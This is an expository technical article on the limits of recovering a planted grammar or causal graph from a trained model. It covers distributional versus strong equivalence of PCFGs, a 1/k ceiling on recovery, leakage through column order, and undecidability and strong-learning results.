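# Limits on recovering the true grammar or causal graph from a trained model

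## Generators, trained models and the meaning of identifiability

Training a neural network on text or measurements stores regularities of the data in millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use those weights and the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes on an input) to work out how the network produces its outputs. Some people also hope that if a model has learned the grammar of a language, or the causes at work in a set of medical records, someone who could read the model might learn them from it.

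A grammar or causal graph recovered from a trained model is hard to check, because nobody has a complete grammar of English, or a complete causal graph of a hospital's patients, to compare it with. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for the field. A *testbed* is an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers write their own *generator* (the grammar, automaton or causal model that produces the training data), train a model on its output, and then test whether an investigator can recover the generator from the model.

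Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a family of artificial grammars, sampled strings of up to 729 symbols from them and trained GPT-2-style networks on the strings alone. They then fitted probes, simple predictors that read a chosen label from a model's activations, and found that the activations encoded the grammars' hidden symbols almost perfectly. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, generated sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. Such a model jumps at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each. The study tried to recover the jump probabilities from the activations of small transformers trained on the sequences.

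Mathematical facts unrelated to neural networks partly limit how well such experiments can work. Some features of a generator cannot be determined from its data, so they cannot be determined from a model trained on that data either.

### Two small generators

A *context-free grammar* consists of visible symbols, hidden symbols, one hidden symbol that starts every derivation, and rules that each rewrite one hidden symbol as a sequence of symbols. Here is one with a single hidden symbol, S, and a probability on each rule:

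$$S \to a\,S\,b \;\;(1/2), \qquad S \to a\,b \;\;(1/2)$$

Half the time, the second rule applies first and produces the string ab. Otherwise, the first rule puts an a and a b around a new S, and the choice repeats. The string aabb uses each rule once, so its probability is 1/4. A string of n a's followed by n b's has probability $2^{-n}$. Each derivation also builds a tree. In the tree for aabb, the inner ab is a unit under its own S, with the outer a and b on either side, but the string doesn't show this grouping.

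The probabilities make this a *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG). Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, give the standard definition, in which the probabilities of the rules for each hidden symbol add up to 1. They also point out that small grammars are practical to work with because training on them takes little compute and the researcher has exact access to the process that generates the data.

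A *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) is a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. In a causal DAG, an arrow means that one variable directly causes another. The probability of any full set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For example, in the graph rain → wet pavement, if it rains on 20% of days and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of other days, then rain and a wet pavement coincide on 18% of days (0.2 × 0.9), and the pavement is wet on 26% of days (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1).

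A causal graph also predicts the effects of *interventions*. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, describe an intervention as disconnecting a variable from its usual causes and setting its value from outside. If someone hoses down the pavement every morning, it still rains on 20% of days, whereas it rained on 69% of the days when an observer merely finds the pavement wet.

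### Training as fitting a distribution

A language model of the usual kind outputs, for each prefix of a string, a probability for every possible next symbol. Multiplying these along a string gives a probability for the whole string. The model thus defines a distribution Q over strings, just as the grammar defines a distribution P. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log Q(x) over the training strings, and with unlimited data that average is

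$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The entropy H(P) depends only on the generator, and no model's average loss can be lower. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P, and it is zero only when the two agree. For the grammar above, the entropy is exactly 2 bits per string. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to another a, where the grammar assigns 0.5, has an average loss of about 2.06 bits, and the extra 0.06 is the divergence. Neither term contains a tree or a hidden symbol. The same is true of causal data. If each row of a table is written as a string of values, the network fits the joint distribution, and the loss contains none of the causal graph's arrows.

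Real networks come close to the minimum. On the hardest of their main grammars, Allen-Zhu and Li measured a divergence of 0.00455 for plain GPT-2 and 0.00043 for a variant whose attention uses the relative positions of symbols.

### Identifiability

Two generators are *distributionally equivalent* if they give every possible observation the same probability. An *equivalence class* is a set of candidate generators that cannot be distinguished using a given kind of data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call a feature of the generator identified if it takes the same value throughout each class. A feature can therefore be identifiable even when the whole generator is not. In the example, the data determine that the a's and b's match in number but not which tree produced them, because the rules S → a B (always), B → S b (1/2) and B → b (1/2)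 give every string the same probability as before and bracket it differently.

Exact recovery of the generator is usually too much to ask for, and for a dull reason. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2018), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, point out that one can permute the k hidden symbols of any PCFG without changing the data, so each class has at least k! members. Nobody minds failing to recover the name of a hidden symbol. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, therefore separate strong identifiability, where equal data distributions imply identical candidates, from identifiability up to an equivalence:

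$$P_{G_1} = P_{G_2} \;\Rightarrow\; G_1 \sim G_2.$$

A class is identifiable if any two candidates that give the same data distribution differ only in ways declared not to matter. Whether two candidates give the same distribution is a mathematical fact, but researchers must choose which differences matter. If they declare only the names of hidden symbols irrelevant, the two grammars for matched a's and b's count as different, and the class is not identifiable. If they also declare the bracketing irrelevant, this pair does not prevent the class from being identifiable.

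The definition also depends on which candidates are being considered and on what the investigator observes. Someone who sees only the first word of each sentence faces much larger classes than someone who sees whole sentences. Even infinitely many whole sentences may not suffice. Hsu and colleagues tested this numerically by picking a random parameter setting and checking whether the parameters could move in some direction without changing any sentence's probability. For a general PCFG, in a version where every tree shape is equally likely, they found such a direction at sentence lengths of three, four and five words, and they believe the same holds at every length.

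In *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, Liang and Klein (2008) distinguish identifiability error from three more familiar kinds of error in algorithms that learn grammar from raw sentences. Estimation error comes from having too few examples, optimisation error from training that gets stuck short of the best fit, and approximation error from a best fit that gets the structure wrong. More data reduces estimation error, and in their experiments it could also reduce optimisation error. Identifiability error occurs when several solutions tie for the best fit, so neither more data nor more computation can reveal which is correct. For example, a PCFG can fit data from a hidden Markov model perfectly with trees that always branch left or with trees that always branch right.

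With trained networks, recovery can also fail because the probe is too weak to find structure that is present. In X's hardest setting, where the visible symbols reveal little about the hidden state, the recovered jump probabilities were no better than those computed from random state labels (0.360 against 0.359 on a divergence measure where lower is better). The clustering step may have missed the states, or training may have stopped too early to capture so faint a signal, since it ended once the loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the optimum. The result therefore does not show that another set of jump probabilities would have fitted the symbols equally well.

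### The 1/k ceiling

Suppose researchers choose a generator G, sample a dataset D from it and train a model M on D. Random initial weights and the shuffling of the data also affect M, but these do not depend on G. Then

$$P(M\mid G)=\sum_D P(M\mid D)\,P(D\mid G).$$

G appears only in the last factor. If G₁ and G₂ are distributionally equivalent, every dataset of independent samples has the same probability under both, whatever its size. The two sums then agree term by term, and P(M | G₁) = P(M | G₂). Bayes' rule does the rest:

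$$\frac{P(G_1\mid M)}{P(G_2\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid G_1)}{P(M\mid G_2)}\cdot\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}=\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

Inspecting the trained model M does not change the odds between the two generators. This holds even if M covers everything there is to inspect, including the weights, the activations and every checkpoint saved during training. Training may well favour one internal structure over another, but it does so to the same degree whichever generator produced the data.

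Statisticians know this result in a general form. Florens and Simoni write that, given the identified part of a model, the data do not revise the prior on the rest. *The Bayesian Way* makes the same point and complains that many analysts overlook it and report interval estimates for non-identifiable parameters.

Now take k equivalent candidates and let the researchers plant each with probability 1/k. An investigator studies M and names candidate i with overall probability $r_i$. Since M has the same distribution whichever candidate the researchers planted, $r_i$ does not depend on the planting either. The chance of naming the right one is

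$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,r_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{k},$$

because the $r_i$ add up to at most 1. With five candidates the ceiling is 20%, and a bigger network or a cleverer probe leaves it at 20%. If the candidates are not equally likely, the ceiling is the prior probability of the likeliest one.

This is an average over plantings, so success with a single generator may come entirely from the investigator's habit of always giving the same answer. For example, an investigator who always answers "right-branching" scores 100% in a testbed that contains only right-branching grammars.

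Information theory gives a more general argument for the same limit. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use the data processing inequality, by which an estimate computed from samples cannot carry more information about the hidden index than the samples do. Samples from equivalent generators carry no information about the index, so neither does the estimate. Scarlett and Cevher then use Fano's inequality to convert information into a lower bound on the error rate, but here that bound is looser than the one from direct counting. With four candidates the bound is 1/2, while the true minimum is 3/4, and with two candidates the bound is zero.

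### How a testbed can break the premises

The derivation has two premises. The data must be the only channel from the generator to the investigator, and the equivalence must be exact.

It is easy to open a second channel by accident. A column name such as "cause_1" does so, and column order can too. Kitson and Constantinou generated data from 16 known causal networks, with 8 to 109 variables each, and varied the column order. One popular algorithm, hill climbing, builds a graph by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. When both directions of a new arrow improve the score equally, column order determines which one the algorithm picks. If the columns run from causes to effects, it picks the correct direction in every such tie. Moving from the worst order to this best one raised the mean F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, by 0.412. Moving from alphabetical to best order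 raised it by 0.215, more than the 0.161 gained from a hundred times as much data. Because they scored equivalence classes, these differences were not limited to arrows whose direction the data could never have settled. A researcher who saves variables in the order a simulator creates them therefore reveals part of the true graph. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) states that column order is arbitrary and ideally has no effect on the learned graph.

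Grammars have the same weakness if tokens are numbered category by category, but shuffling the numbers removes it. A word's position can also reveal its category, though that clue is in the strings themselves. The artificial grammar in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) puts four word categories in a fixed order. The study added a filler word at the beginning or end of every string so that a model could not sort words by fixed position alone. If the investigator is itself a language model, it may recall the planted answer from its training data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a diverse set of tasks partly to reduce that risk.

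*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) shows that simulated data can also reveal the causal order, because in common simulation schemes a variable's variance reflects its place in that order. A baseline can exploit this by sorting the variables by variance and then selecting each one's parents. The other premise fails here because the simulator's conventions make it possible to distinguish graphs that would be equivalent in general, even though the data are still the only source of information.

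Enough data can distinguish nearly equivalent grammars. The grammar with recursion probability 0.5 and its neighbour with 0.6 differ by about 0.06 bits per string, so a thousand strings provide about 59 bits of evidence for the true one on average. A model trained on those strings may preserve less of this evidence than the strings themselves contain.

The candidates may also be families of generators with adjustable probabilities. *Uncertain identification* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella, 2020) shows that data can shift the odds between two families that fit the same distributions if the families have different priors over those distributions. For example, a family A → B and a family B → A can each reproduce any joint distribution of two binary variables A and B. If each adjustable probability has a uniform prior, observing (A=1, B=1) and then (A=1, B=0) has probability 1/18 under the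 first family and 1/24 under the second, so even odds move to 4:3. This shift comes from the priors, which in a testbed are set by how the researchers draw the probabilities. The 1/k ceiling therefore applies to fully specified generators, or to families that have the same prior over data distributions.

### Four objects to keep apart

Discussions of recovery easily slide between things that need separate names:

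- the *generator*, such as the two-rule grammar, with its trees;
- the *data distribution*, here $2^{-n}$ for each string of n a's and n b's;
- the *computation* the trained model performs to produce its probabilities;
- the *description* an investigator reports after studying the model.

Several generators can share a data distribution, as the second grammar for matched a's and b's showed, and so can several computations. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on this language and then gave it prompts that the grammar can never produce, such as abaa. These prompts have probability zero under the training distribution, so the loss does not depend on how the model continues them. The model still completed them with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time. Two further models, trained with extra helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal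 test loss but differed widely on the same prompts. Inferring the computation from the fit to the data would give the same answer for all three models, so it would be wrong for at least two of them.

Some testbeds build a known computation into the network itself. One is InterpBench, the collection on which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* builds its benchmark of 84 circuits. InterpBench starts from short programs that a compiler called Tracr turns into transformers, then produces networks with the same circuits but more natural-looking weights. The 1/k ceiling does not apply to these networks, because the program shapes them directly and not only through data. Success on them is evidence that a method can find a known computation, but not that it can recover a grammar from a model trained only on strings.

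A recovered description can also be nearly right about the generator without describing what the network computes. In X's easiest setting, the jump probabilities recovered from trained transformers had a divergence of 0.114 from the true ones, far below the 0.379 obtained after shuffling the state labels. But an untrained transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing, gave 0.120.

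## Grammars that produce the same strings with different trees

Each string has the same probability under both grammars for matched a's and b's, but the two grammars assign it different trees. Some other pairs of grammars generate the same strings with different probabilities, so the string frequencies in the training data are evidence about which grammar produced it.

### Weak, distributional and strong equivalence

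Two grammars are *weakly equivalent* if they generate the same set of strings, even if their trees or probabilities differ. They are *distributionally equivalent* if they also give each string the same probability, and *strongly equivalent* if they generate the same trees, up to renaming of the hidden symbols. Clark (2013), in *Learning Trees from Strings*, defines strong equivalence precisely as the existence of a one-to-one matching of hidden symbols that turns one grammar's rules into the other's.

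Strong equivalence implies weak equivalence. Distributional equivalence also implies weak equivalence, because a probabilistic grammar generates exactly the strings with probability above zero. But strong and distributional equivalence do not imply each other. The table compares four grammars with the grammar S → aS (1/3), S → a (2/3), which generates strings of one or more a's.

| Grammar | Weakly equivalent | Distributionally equivalent | Strongly equivalent |
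|---|---|---|---|
| T → aT (1/3), T → a (2/3) | yes | yes | yes |
| S → aS (1/2), S → a (1/2) | yes | no | yes |
| S → Sa (1/3), S → a (2/3) | yes | yes | no |
| S → SS (1/3), S → a (2/3) | yes | no | no |

In the early 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished the set of sentences a grammar weakly generates from the set of structures it strongly generates. According to Clark, mathematicians have since mostly studied weak generation, while many linguists care about the structures and consider the results on strings largely irrelevant. But linguists have little direct evidence about the structures, because they observe strings and speakers' intuitions about what the strings mean.

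Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. According to Donald Knuth's *Context-Free Multilanguages*, some early work used "strong equivalence" for grammars that agree on which strings have no tree, one tree, or more than one. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof, 2014) applies "strongly" to grammars that are distributionally equivalent in the sense used here.

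A grammar is *ambiguous* if it gives some string more than one tree, as a grammar of English should for "old men and women", where "old" may or may not apply to the women. The probability of a string under a PCFG is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. Someone who knows an ambiguous grammar perfectly may still be unable to tell which tree produced a particular sentence. With equivalent grammars, the uncertainty is about which grammar produced the data, and it can arise even when each grammar gives every string just one tree.

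### Left, right and flat

The simplest case is the pair

$$S \to a\,S \;\;(1/3), \quad S \to a \;\;(2/3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \to S\,a \;\;(1/3), \quad S \to a \;\;(2/3).$$

Both grammars produce n a's by using their recursive rule n − 1 times and then stopping, so both give the string probability $(1/3)^{n-1}(2/3)$, which is 2/3 for a, 2/9 for aa and 2/27 for aaa. For aaa, the first grammar builds the right-branching tree [a [a [a]]], and the second builds the left-branching tree [[[a] a] a]. Neither grammar is ambiguous. If researchers toss a coin to decide which grammar generates the training data, the 1/k ceiling limits an investigator of the trained model to a 50% chance of naming it.

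The equivalence class contains far more than these two grammars. For example, S can be split into two hidden symbols that alternate: S → aT (1/3), S → a (2/3), T → aS (1/3), T → a (2/3). This grammar has the same brackets and probabilities as the right-branching one, but its labels alternate, and no renaming removes that difference. The same construction works with any larger number of symbols. Clark notes that every non-empty context-free language has infinitely many grammars that are not strongly equivalent, and that adding probabilities does not help. The ceiling on recovery in a particular testbed therefore depends on how many members of the class the researchers might plant.

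Recursion isn't needed either. Suppose S always becomes A B C, where A produces "the", B produces "red" or "old" with equal probability, and C produces "barn" or "door" with equal probability. Each of the four phrases has probability 1/4. The rule S → A B C builds a flat tree with three branches. Two replacements give the same phrases the same probabilities:

- S → A X and X → B C, which groups "red barn";
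- S → Y C and Y → A B, which groups "the red".

The new rules all have probability 1, so they add a bracket but no choice between rules. A linguist would want to treat "red barn" as a unit, perhaps because it appears as one elsewhere in the language. But a grammar can always generate those other occurrences with separate rules, so the argument for the unit depends on preferring compact grammars, not on the string probabilities alone.

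Three symbols can be grouped into three different trees, four into 11 and five into 45. In a grammar with ten different three-symbol rules, each rule has three options, so there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 grammars with the same distribution over strings. *Strong learning of some Probabilistic Multiple Context-Free Grammars* (Clark, 2021) shows the same problem in a language whose only string is cd. In its grammars, which are richer than context-free ones, a single hidden symbol can generate a pair of strings. The string cd can therefore come from one hidden symbol that produces c and d together, or from two that produce one letter each.

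### When frequencies tell grammars apart

The last row of the table behaves differently. The grammar S → SS (1/3), S → a (2/3), called the doubling grammar below, generates exactly the same strings as the right-branching grammar. Both give the string a probability 2/3. To produce aa, the doubling grammar must double once and then turn both copies of S into a:

$$P(aa) = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148,$$

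whereas the right-branching grammar gives aa a probability of 2/9, or 0.222. The doubling grammar is also ambiguous. The string aaa has two trees, since either the first two a's or the last two can form a unit, and each tree has probability 8/243. Their sum, 16/243, is again below the right-branching grammar's 2/27. From four a's onwards the order reverses, and the average length is 2 under the doubling grammar and 1.5 under the other.

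Changing the rule probabilities can't make the two grammars assign the same probability to every string. If the doubling rule has probability q and the right-branching rule has probability p, the probabilities of the string a match only when p = q. The probabilities of aa then match only if q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q), which holds only when q is 0 or 1.

A well-trained model would show the difference in its ordinary outputs. After aa, it should end the string with probability 2/3 if its data came from the right-branching grammar and 4/9 if they came from the doubling grammar. Each string from the right-branching grammar supplies on average about 0.10 bits of evidence against the doubling grammar, so a hundred strings favour the right-branching grammar by roughly a thousand to one. The 1/k ceiling therefore need not apply to grammars that are only weakly equivalent.

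Ruling out the right-branching grammar still doesn't settle the trees. The following grammar gives every string the same probability as the doubling grammar:

$$S \to a \;\;(2/3), \quad S \to a\,T \;\;(1/3), \quad T \to S \;\;(2/3), \quad T \to S\,T \;\;(1/3).$$

This grammar never groups the first two a's of aaa, because its first step always separates the first a from the rest. The doubling grammar groups them half the time that it produces aaa.

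Weak equivalence sets the limit for a learner that sees strings without their frequencies. Clark considers a learner that reads an endless list of a language's strings, in any order and with any repetitions. Any such list for one grammar is also a list for every weakly equivalent grammar, so if a class contains two weakly equivalent grammars that are not strongly equivalent, no learner can be sure of reaching the right trees for both. In Clark's example, each string has some number of a's, then one c, then the same number of b's. A simple learning procedure settles on a small grammar if the list starts with very short strings, but on a larger, more ambiguous grammar for the same language if the list starts with acb and aacbb.

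### Counting the lost degrees of freedom

It is harder to see from examples how often such collisions happen across a whole family of grammars. Hsu and colleagues turned the question into linear algebra. In their PCFG, every rule replaces a hidden symbol with either two hidden symbols or one word, and the parameters are the probabilities of each starting symbol, each pair of children and each word. In an ordinary PCFG, the hidden symbols influence the shape of the tree because each can have its own chance of branching. Hsu and colleagues make every shape equally likely, which amounts to giving all hidden symbols the same chance of branching.

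Their test uses the function μ that maps the n parameters θ to the observed probabilities, such as the probability of every possible three-word sentence. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of μ, with a row for each observed probability and a column for each parameter. If its rank is n, any small change to the parameters alters at least one observed probability. If the rank is lower, the parameters can move in some direction without changing any of the observed probabilities.

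One-word sentences show how this works. Suppose the hidden symbol is A with probability p and B otherwise, and that they produce the word "yes" with probabilities q and r. The only observed quantity is

$$\mu = pq + (1-p)r, \qquad J = (\,q-r,\;\; p,\;\; 1-p\,).$$

The Jacobian has one row, so its rank is at most 1, but identifying three parameters requires rank 3. For example, with p = 1/2, the pairs q = 0.8, r = 0.2 and q = 0.9, r = 0.1 both give "yes" a probability of 0.5.

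Checking the rank at one random parameter setting is enough, because the rank takes its highest value everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Such an exceptional set includes grammars in which all hidden symbols produce the same words with the same probabilities, and those symbols couldn't be told apart anyway. A negative result rules out identifiability, while a positive result only rules out other solutions near the true one, so a distant one may still exist.

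Comparing the number of equations with the number of parameters is not a reliable way to tell whether a grammar is identifiable. Hsu and colleagues describe a restricted PCFG that has more equations than parameters for two-word sentences but is still not identifiable, because some of the equations are redundant. With a vocabulary of four words and two hidden symbols, for example, it has 16 equations for 10 parameters.

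Their cleanest count comes from a dependency model, in which the words link directly to one another and there are no hidden symbols. A sentence of two words has a parent and a child. The model draws the parent word, draws the child word given the parent, and puts the parent first or second with equal probability. With a vocabulary of d words, the joint probabilities of parent and child fill a d × d table that sums to 1, which leaves d² − 1 free numbers. But the observed table is symmetric, since "x y" and "y x" are equally likely whichever word is the parent. It has only d(d + 1)/2 − 1 free numbers. The difference is

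$$(d^2-1)-\left(\frac{d(d+1)}{2}-1\right)=\frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

For two words, x and y, the one lost degree of freedom is how often x is the parent in sentences that contain both. Suppose "x x" and "y y" each have probability 0.3, and "x y" and "y x" each have probability 0.2, so the mixed sentences have a total probability of 0.4. These probabilities are the same whether x is the parent in all of the mixed sentences, half of them or none. With ten words there are 45 such quantities, one for every pair of different words.

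Three-word sentences remove this loss because some of their trees are chains, in which one word depends on the root and the other depends on that word, and these chains break the symmetry. Hsu and colleagues study a version in which the root has the same word frequencies as its descendants. They combine the statistics of two-word and three-word sentences to isolate A² + A, where A is the table of child probabilities given the parent, and then solve for A.

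### Why a general PCFG fails the test

Hsu and colleagues' negative result for the general PCFG covers only sentences of up to five words. An algebraic argument extends it to sentences of any length, for grammars in which every rule of the form they use has positive probability.

Such a grammar with hidden symbols A and B can be rewritten using new symbols A′ and B′, so that A behaves like A′ 90% of the time and like B′ 10% of the time, while B behaves like A′ 10% of the time and like B′ 90% of the time. If a rule has probability 0.30 under A and 0.20 under B, it needs probability 0.3125 under A′ and 0.1875 under B′, because 0.9 × 0.3125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.30. The new rules produce A′ with probability 0.9 and B′ with probability 0.1 wherever an old rule produced A. The new grammar gives every string the same probability as the old one. This works as long as no rule is more than nine times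 as likely under one symbol as under the other, and mixing the symbols less allows larger ratios.

With k hidden symbols, such a mixture has k(k − 1) free parameters, so at least that many degrees of freedom are lost (2 for two symbols and 90 for ten). The argument also holds when each hidden symbol has its own probability of branching, so the uniform choice of tree shape does not cause the failure.

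However, this kind of recoding does not change the probability of each tree shape. The old and new grammars can even have the same rules, once A′ is renamed A and B′ is renamed B, which makes them strongly equivalent as well as distributionally equivalent. They differ in their rule probabilities. So the failure of the rank test does not by itself show that brackets are unrecoverable. The argument that brackets cannot be recovered in general depends on examples such as the left-branching and right-branching pair. The recoding is still a serious obstacle to reading rule probabilities from a model.

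Restricting the rules can remove this ambiguity. In one model that Hsu and colleagues tested, each hidden symbol chooses its left and right children independently. A mixture of two independent choices is usually not independent, so the recoded grammar usually falls outside the class. This model passed the test from length three when the test used the joint probabilities of the first three words, and from length four when it used only pairs of words. The dependency models passed from length three with pairs of words. These results cover sentences of up to nine words and vocabularies of two to eight words, with at least as many words as hidden symbols. Smaller vocabularies need longer sentences. With three hidden symbols and two words, the independent-children model passed on word pairs only from length six. This matters for testbeds because artificial grammars often have few visible symbols.

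Almost no general PCFG satisfies the independence condition by chance. Researchers can choose a grammar that does, but anyone trying to recover it has to know about the restriction, because grammars that violate the condition can still produce the same strings. Other restrictions can make the trees recoverable from strings.

### Can an algorithm check equivalence?

In the examples above, a line of algebra proved that two grammars agree. Checking a grammar recovered from a trained model is harder, because its rules may look nothing like the planted ones. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether the two are weakly equivalent. *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) credits this result to a 1961 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir.

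The proof can start from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles. Each tile has one string on its top half and one on its bottom half, and the aim is to lay tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the tops spell the same string as the bottoms. For example, if tile 1 has a over ab and tile 2 has bc over c, then tile 1 followed by tile 2 spells abc on both halves. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

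de la Higuera and colleagues describe a standard way to turn the tiles into two grammars. One grammar writes the tops of a row of tiles followed by the tile numbers in reverse order, and the other does the same with the bottoms. Both can generate abc21, with the tile numbers as separate symbols, so they share a string exactly because the puzzle has a solution. The strings that at least one of these two grammars fails to generate also form a context-free language. If the puzzle has no solution, that language contains every possible string. An algorithm for weak equivalence could compare it with a grammar for all strings and thereby decide the puzzle, which is impossible.

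If two context-free grammars generate different languages, checking all strings in order of length will eventually find a string that only one of them generates. The search never ends if the languages are the same, so it can't confirm that the grammars are equivalent. Many practical cases are easier than the general undecidability theorem suggests. *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* (2024) compares attempted grammars with a solution grammar for a series of exercises. For strings of a's followed by fewer b's, it lists 85 of 233 attempts as equivalent to the solution and the other 148 as not equivalent. Equivalence can be decided in polynomial time for the deterministic grammars studied in *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence*.

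Strong equivalence is stricter than weak equivalence, but it is decidable, because a program can try every matching between the two grammars' finite sets of hidden symbols. Clark points out that deciding strong equivalence is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling.

No one knows whether an algorithm can decide if two PCFGs define the same distribution. de la Higuera and colleagues report that this problem is interchangeable with a long-standing open one, deciding whether two ordinary context-free grammars give each string the same number of trees. The doubling grammar shows how the two are related. All its trees over a string of n a's have the same probability, so the string's probability is that probability times the number of trees. *Weighted basic parallel processes and combinatorial enumeration* (2024) describes the corresponding problem for grammars with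 general weights as "beyond the reach of current techniques". Antoine Amarilli still listed the tree-counting question as open in a research wiki in April 2026 (Amarilli (2026)). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model, had 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science by October 7, and none of their titles concerns the equivalence of grammars.

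Some special cases have been within reach for longer, including several that suit small testbeds. Balaji, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars*, give complexity bounds for comparing tree counts when the alphabet has one letter, or when the letters always come in fixed blocks, as in the matched a's and b's. In the one-letter case, each grammar becomes a system of polynomial equations. For the doubling grammar, let G(x) be the series whose coefficient at xⁿ is the probability of n a's. It satisfies

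$$G = \tfrac13 G^2 + \tfrac23 x,$$

while the right-branching grammar gives $G = \tfrac13 xG + \tfrac23 x$. Deciding whether two such systems define the same series is a problem in algebra that an algorithm can solve. Hidden Markov models are easier still, with a polynomial-time test for equivalence.

De la Higuera and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute how far apart two arbitrary PCFGs are, whether measured by KL divergence or by the sum of the absolute differences between their string probabilities. That sum equals 2 exactly when the grammars have no string in common, so computing it would again decide the tile puzzle. Researchers can still estimate the KL divergence by sampling strings from one grammar and calculating their probabilities under both.

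A comparison of two grammars can also be limited to strings of a chosen length. *Cocke--Younger--Kasami--Schwartz--Zippel algorithm and relatives* (2022) gives a method for checking whether two unambiguous grammars generate the same strings of that length, in time polynomial in the length and in the sizes of the grammars. Listing the strings one by one could take exponential time. This check does not cover longer strings, so anyone scoring a recovered grammar must decide how much agreement to accept in place of a proof that the grammars are equivalent.

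## Grammars whose trees can be recovered from strings

Strings alone can determine trees if the class of candidate grammars is narrow enough. *Strong learning* means recovering, from strings, a grammar that is strongly equivalent to the one that generated them. No method can do this for all context-free grammars, because every language has infinitely many grammars with different trees. Every positive result therefore assumes something about the grammar in advance, which rules out grammars that generate the same strings with different trees.

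Sometimes the assumed class of grammars alone determines how every string is bracketed. Clark points out that older algorithms for learning finite automata from strings already count as strong learners, provided they reduce their answer to the smallest automaton for the language. But an automaton's trees always branch to the right, so the investigator knows the brackets before seeing any data.

### Substitutable languages

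Clark's own result, from 2013, concerns *substitutable* languages. In such a language, any two strings that can both fill some gap can fill all the same gaps. The language of matched a's and b's is not substitutable. Both a and aab can precede a final b, as in ab and aabb, but only a can precede abb, because aababb is not in the language. The language becomes substitutable if a c marks the middle of each string, as in c, acb and aacbb.

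This property lets a learner generalize from a single shared context. Once c and acb have both appeared as whole strings, they must be interchangeable everywhere. Replacing the c in acb with acb therefore gives another valid string, aacbb.

The strings and parts of strings in a substitutable language fall into classes whose members are interchangeable. Clark gives hidden symbols only to *prime* classes, which are those that cannot result from joining two other classes end to end. The language with c in the middle has three: the whole language, the class containing only a, and the class containing only b. The strings cb, acbb, aacbbb and so on also form a class, but it is not prime, since each of them is a string of the language followed by b. Apart from a start symbol that rewrites as C, the canonical grammar is

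$$C \to A\,C\,B, \quad C \to c, \quad A \to a, \quad B \to b.$$

The restriction to prime classes excludes the alternative rules C → A D and D → C B, which generate the same strings but group each inner C with the b on its right. Clark also excludes rules that are longer than necessary, such as C → A A C B B, because the A C B inside it already forms a C. Each substitutable language with finitely many prime classes then has a single grammar, and Clark proves that an algorithm converges to it from strings, with c and acb being enough data for the language in this example.

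Clark's algorithm recovers the researchers' trees only if they generated the data with the canonical grammar. For example, all strings in the language of one or more a's are interchangeable, so they form one prime class, and the canonical grammar is the doubling grammar, C → C C, C → a. The algorithm would return these rules even if the right-branching grammar had generated the data, because it ignores string frequencies.

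In Clark's example from propositional logic, a textbook grammar joins two formulas with "or" in one step, so A and B are at the same level in the tree for (A ∨ B). The canonical grammar instead groups A with ∨, because "A ∨" can replace ¬ in (¬B). Clark considers the resulting trees adequate for working out what a formula means, but they would count as errors in a testbed that planted the textbook grammar. Clark also acknowledges that natural languages are not substitutable.

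### Anchored grammars

Frequencies allow a different assumption. Clark and Fijalkow, in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, study PCFGs in which every rule rewrites a hidden symbol as either two hidden symbols or one word. They call such a grammar *anchored* if each hidden symbol produces at least one word that no other hidden symbol produces. In English, "he" could anchor the noun phrase.

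Anchors tie hidden symbols to observable contexts. Every "he" comes from a noun phrase, so the contexts of "he" occur in the same proportions as the contexts of noun phrases in general. To find out how often a hidden symbol A produces some other word d, one can compare d with A's anchor a in each context where a occurs. Let E(a) be the average number of a's per string, and let P(l a r) be the probability of the string with l before a and r after it. Then the average number of times per string that A produces d is

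$$E(A\to d) = E(a)\cdot \min_{l,\,r}\frac{P(l\,d\,r)}{P(l\,a\,r)}.$$

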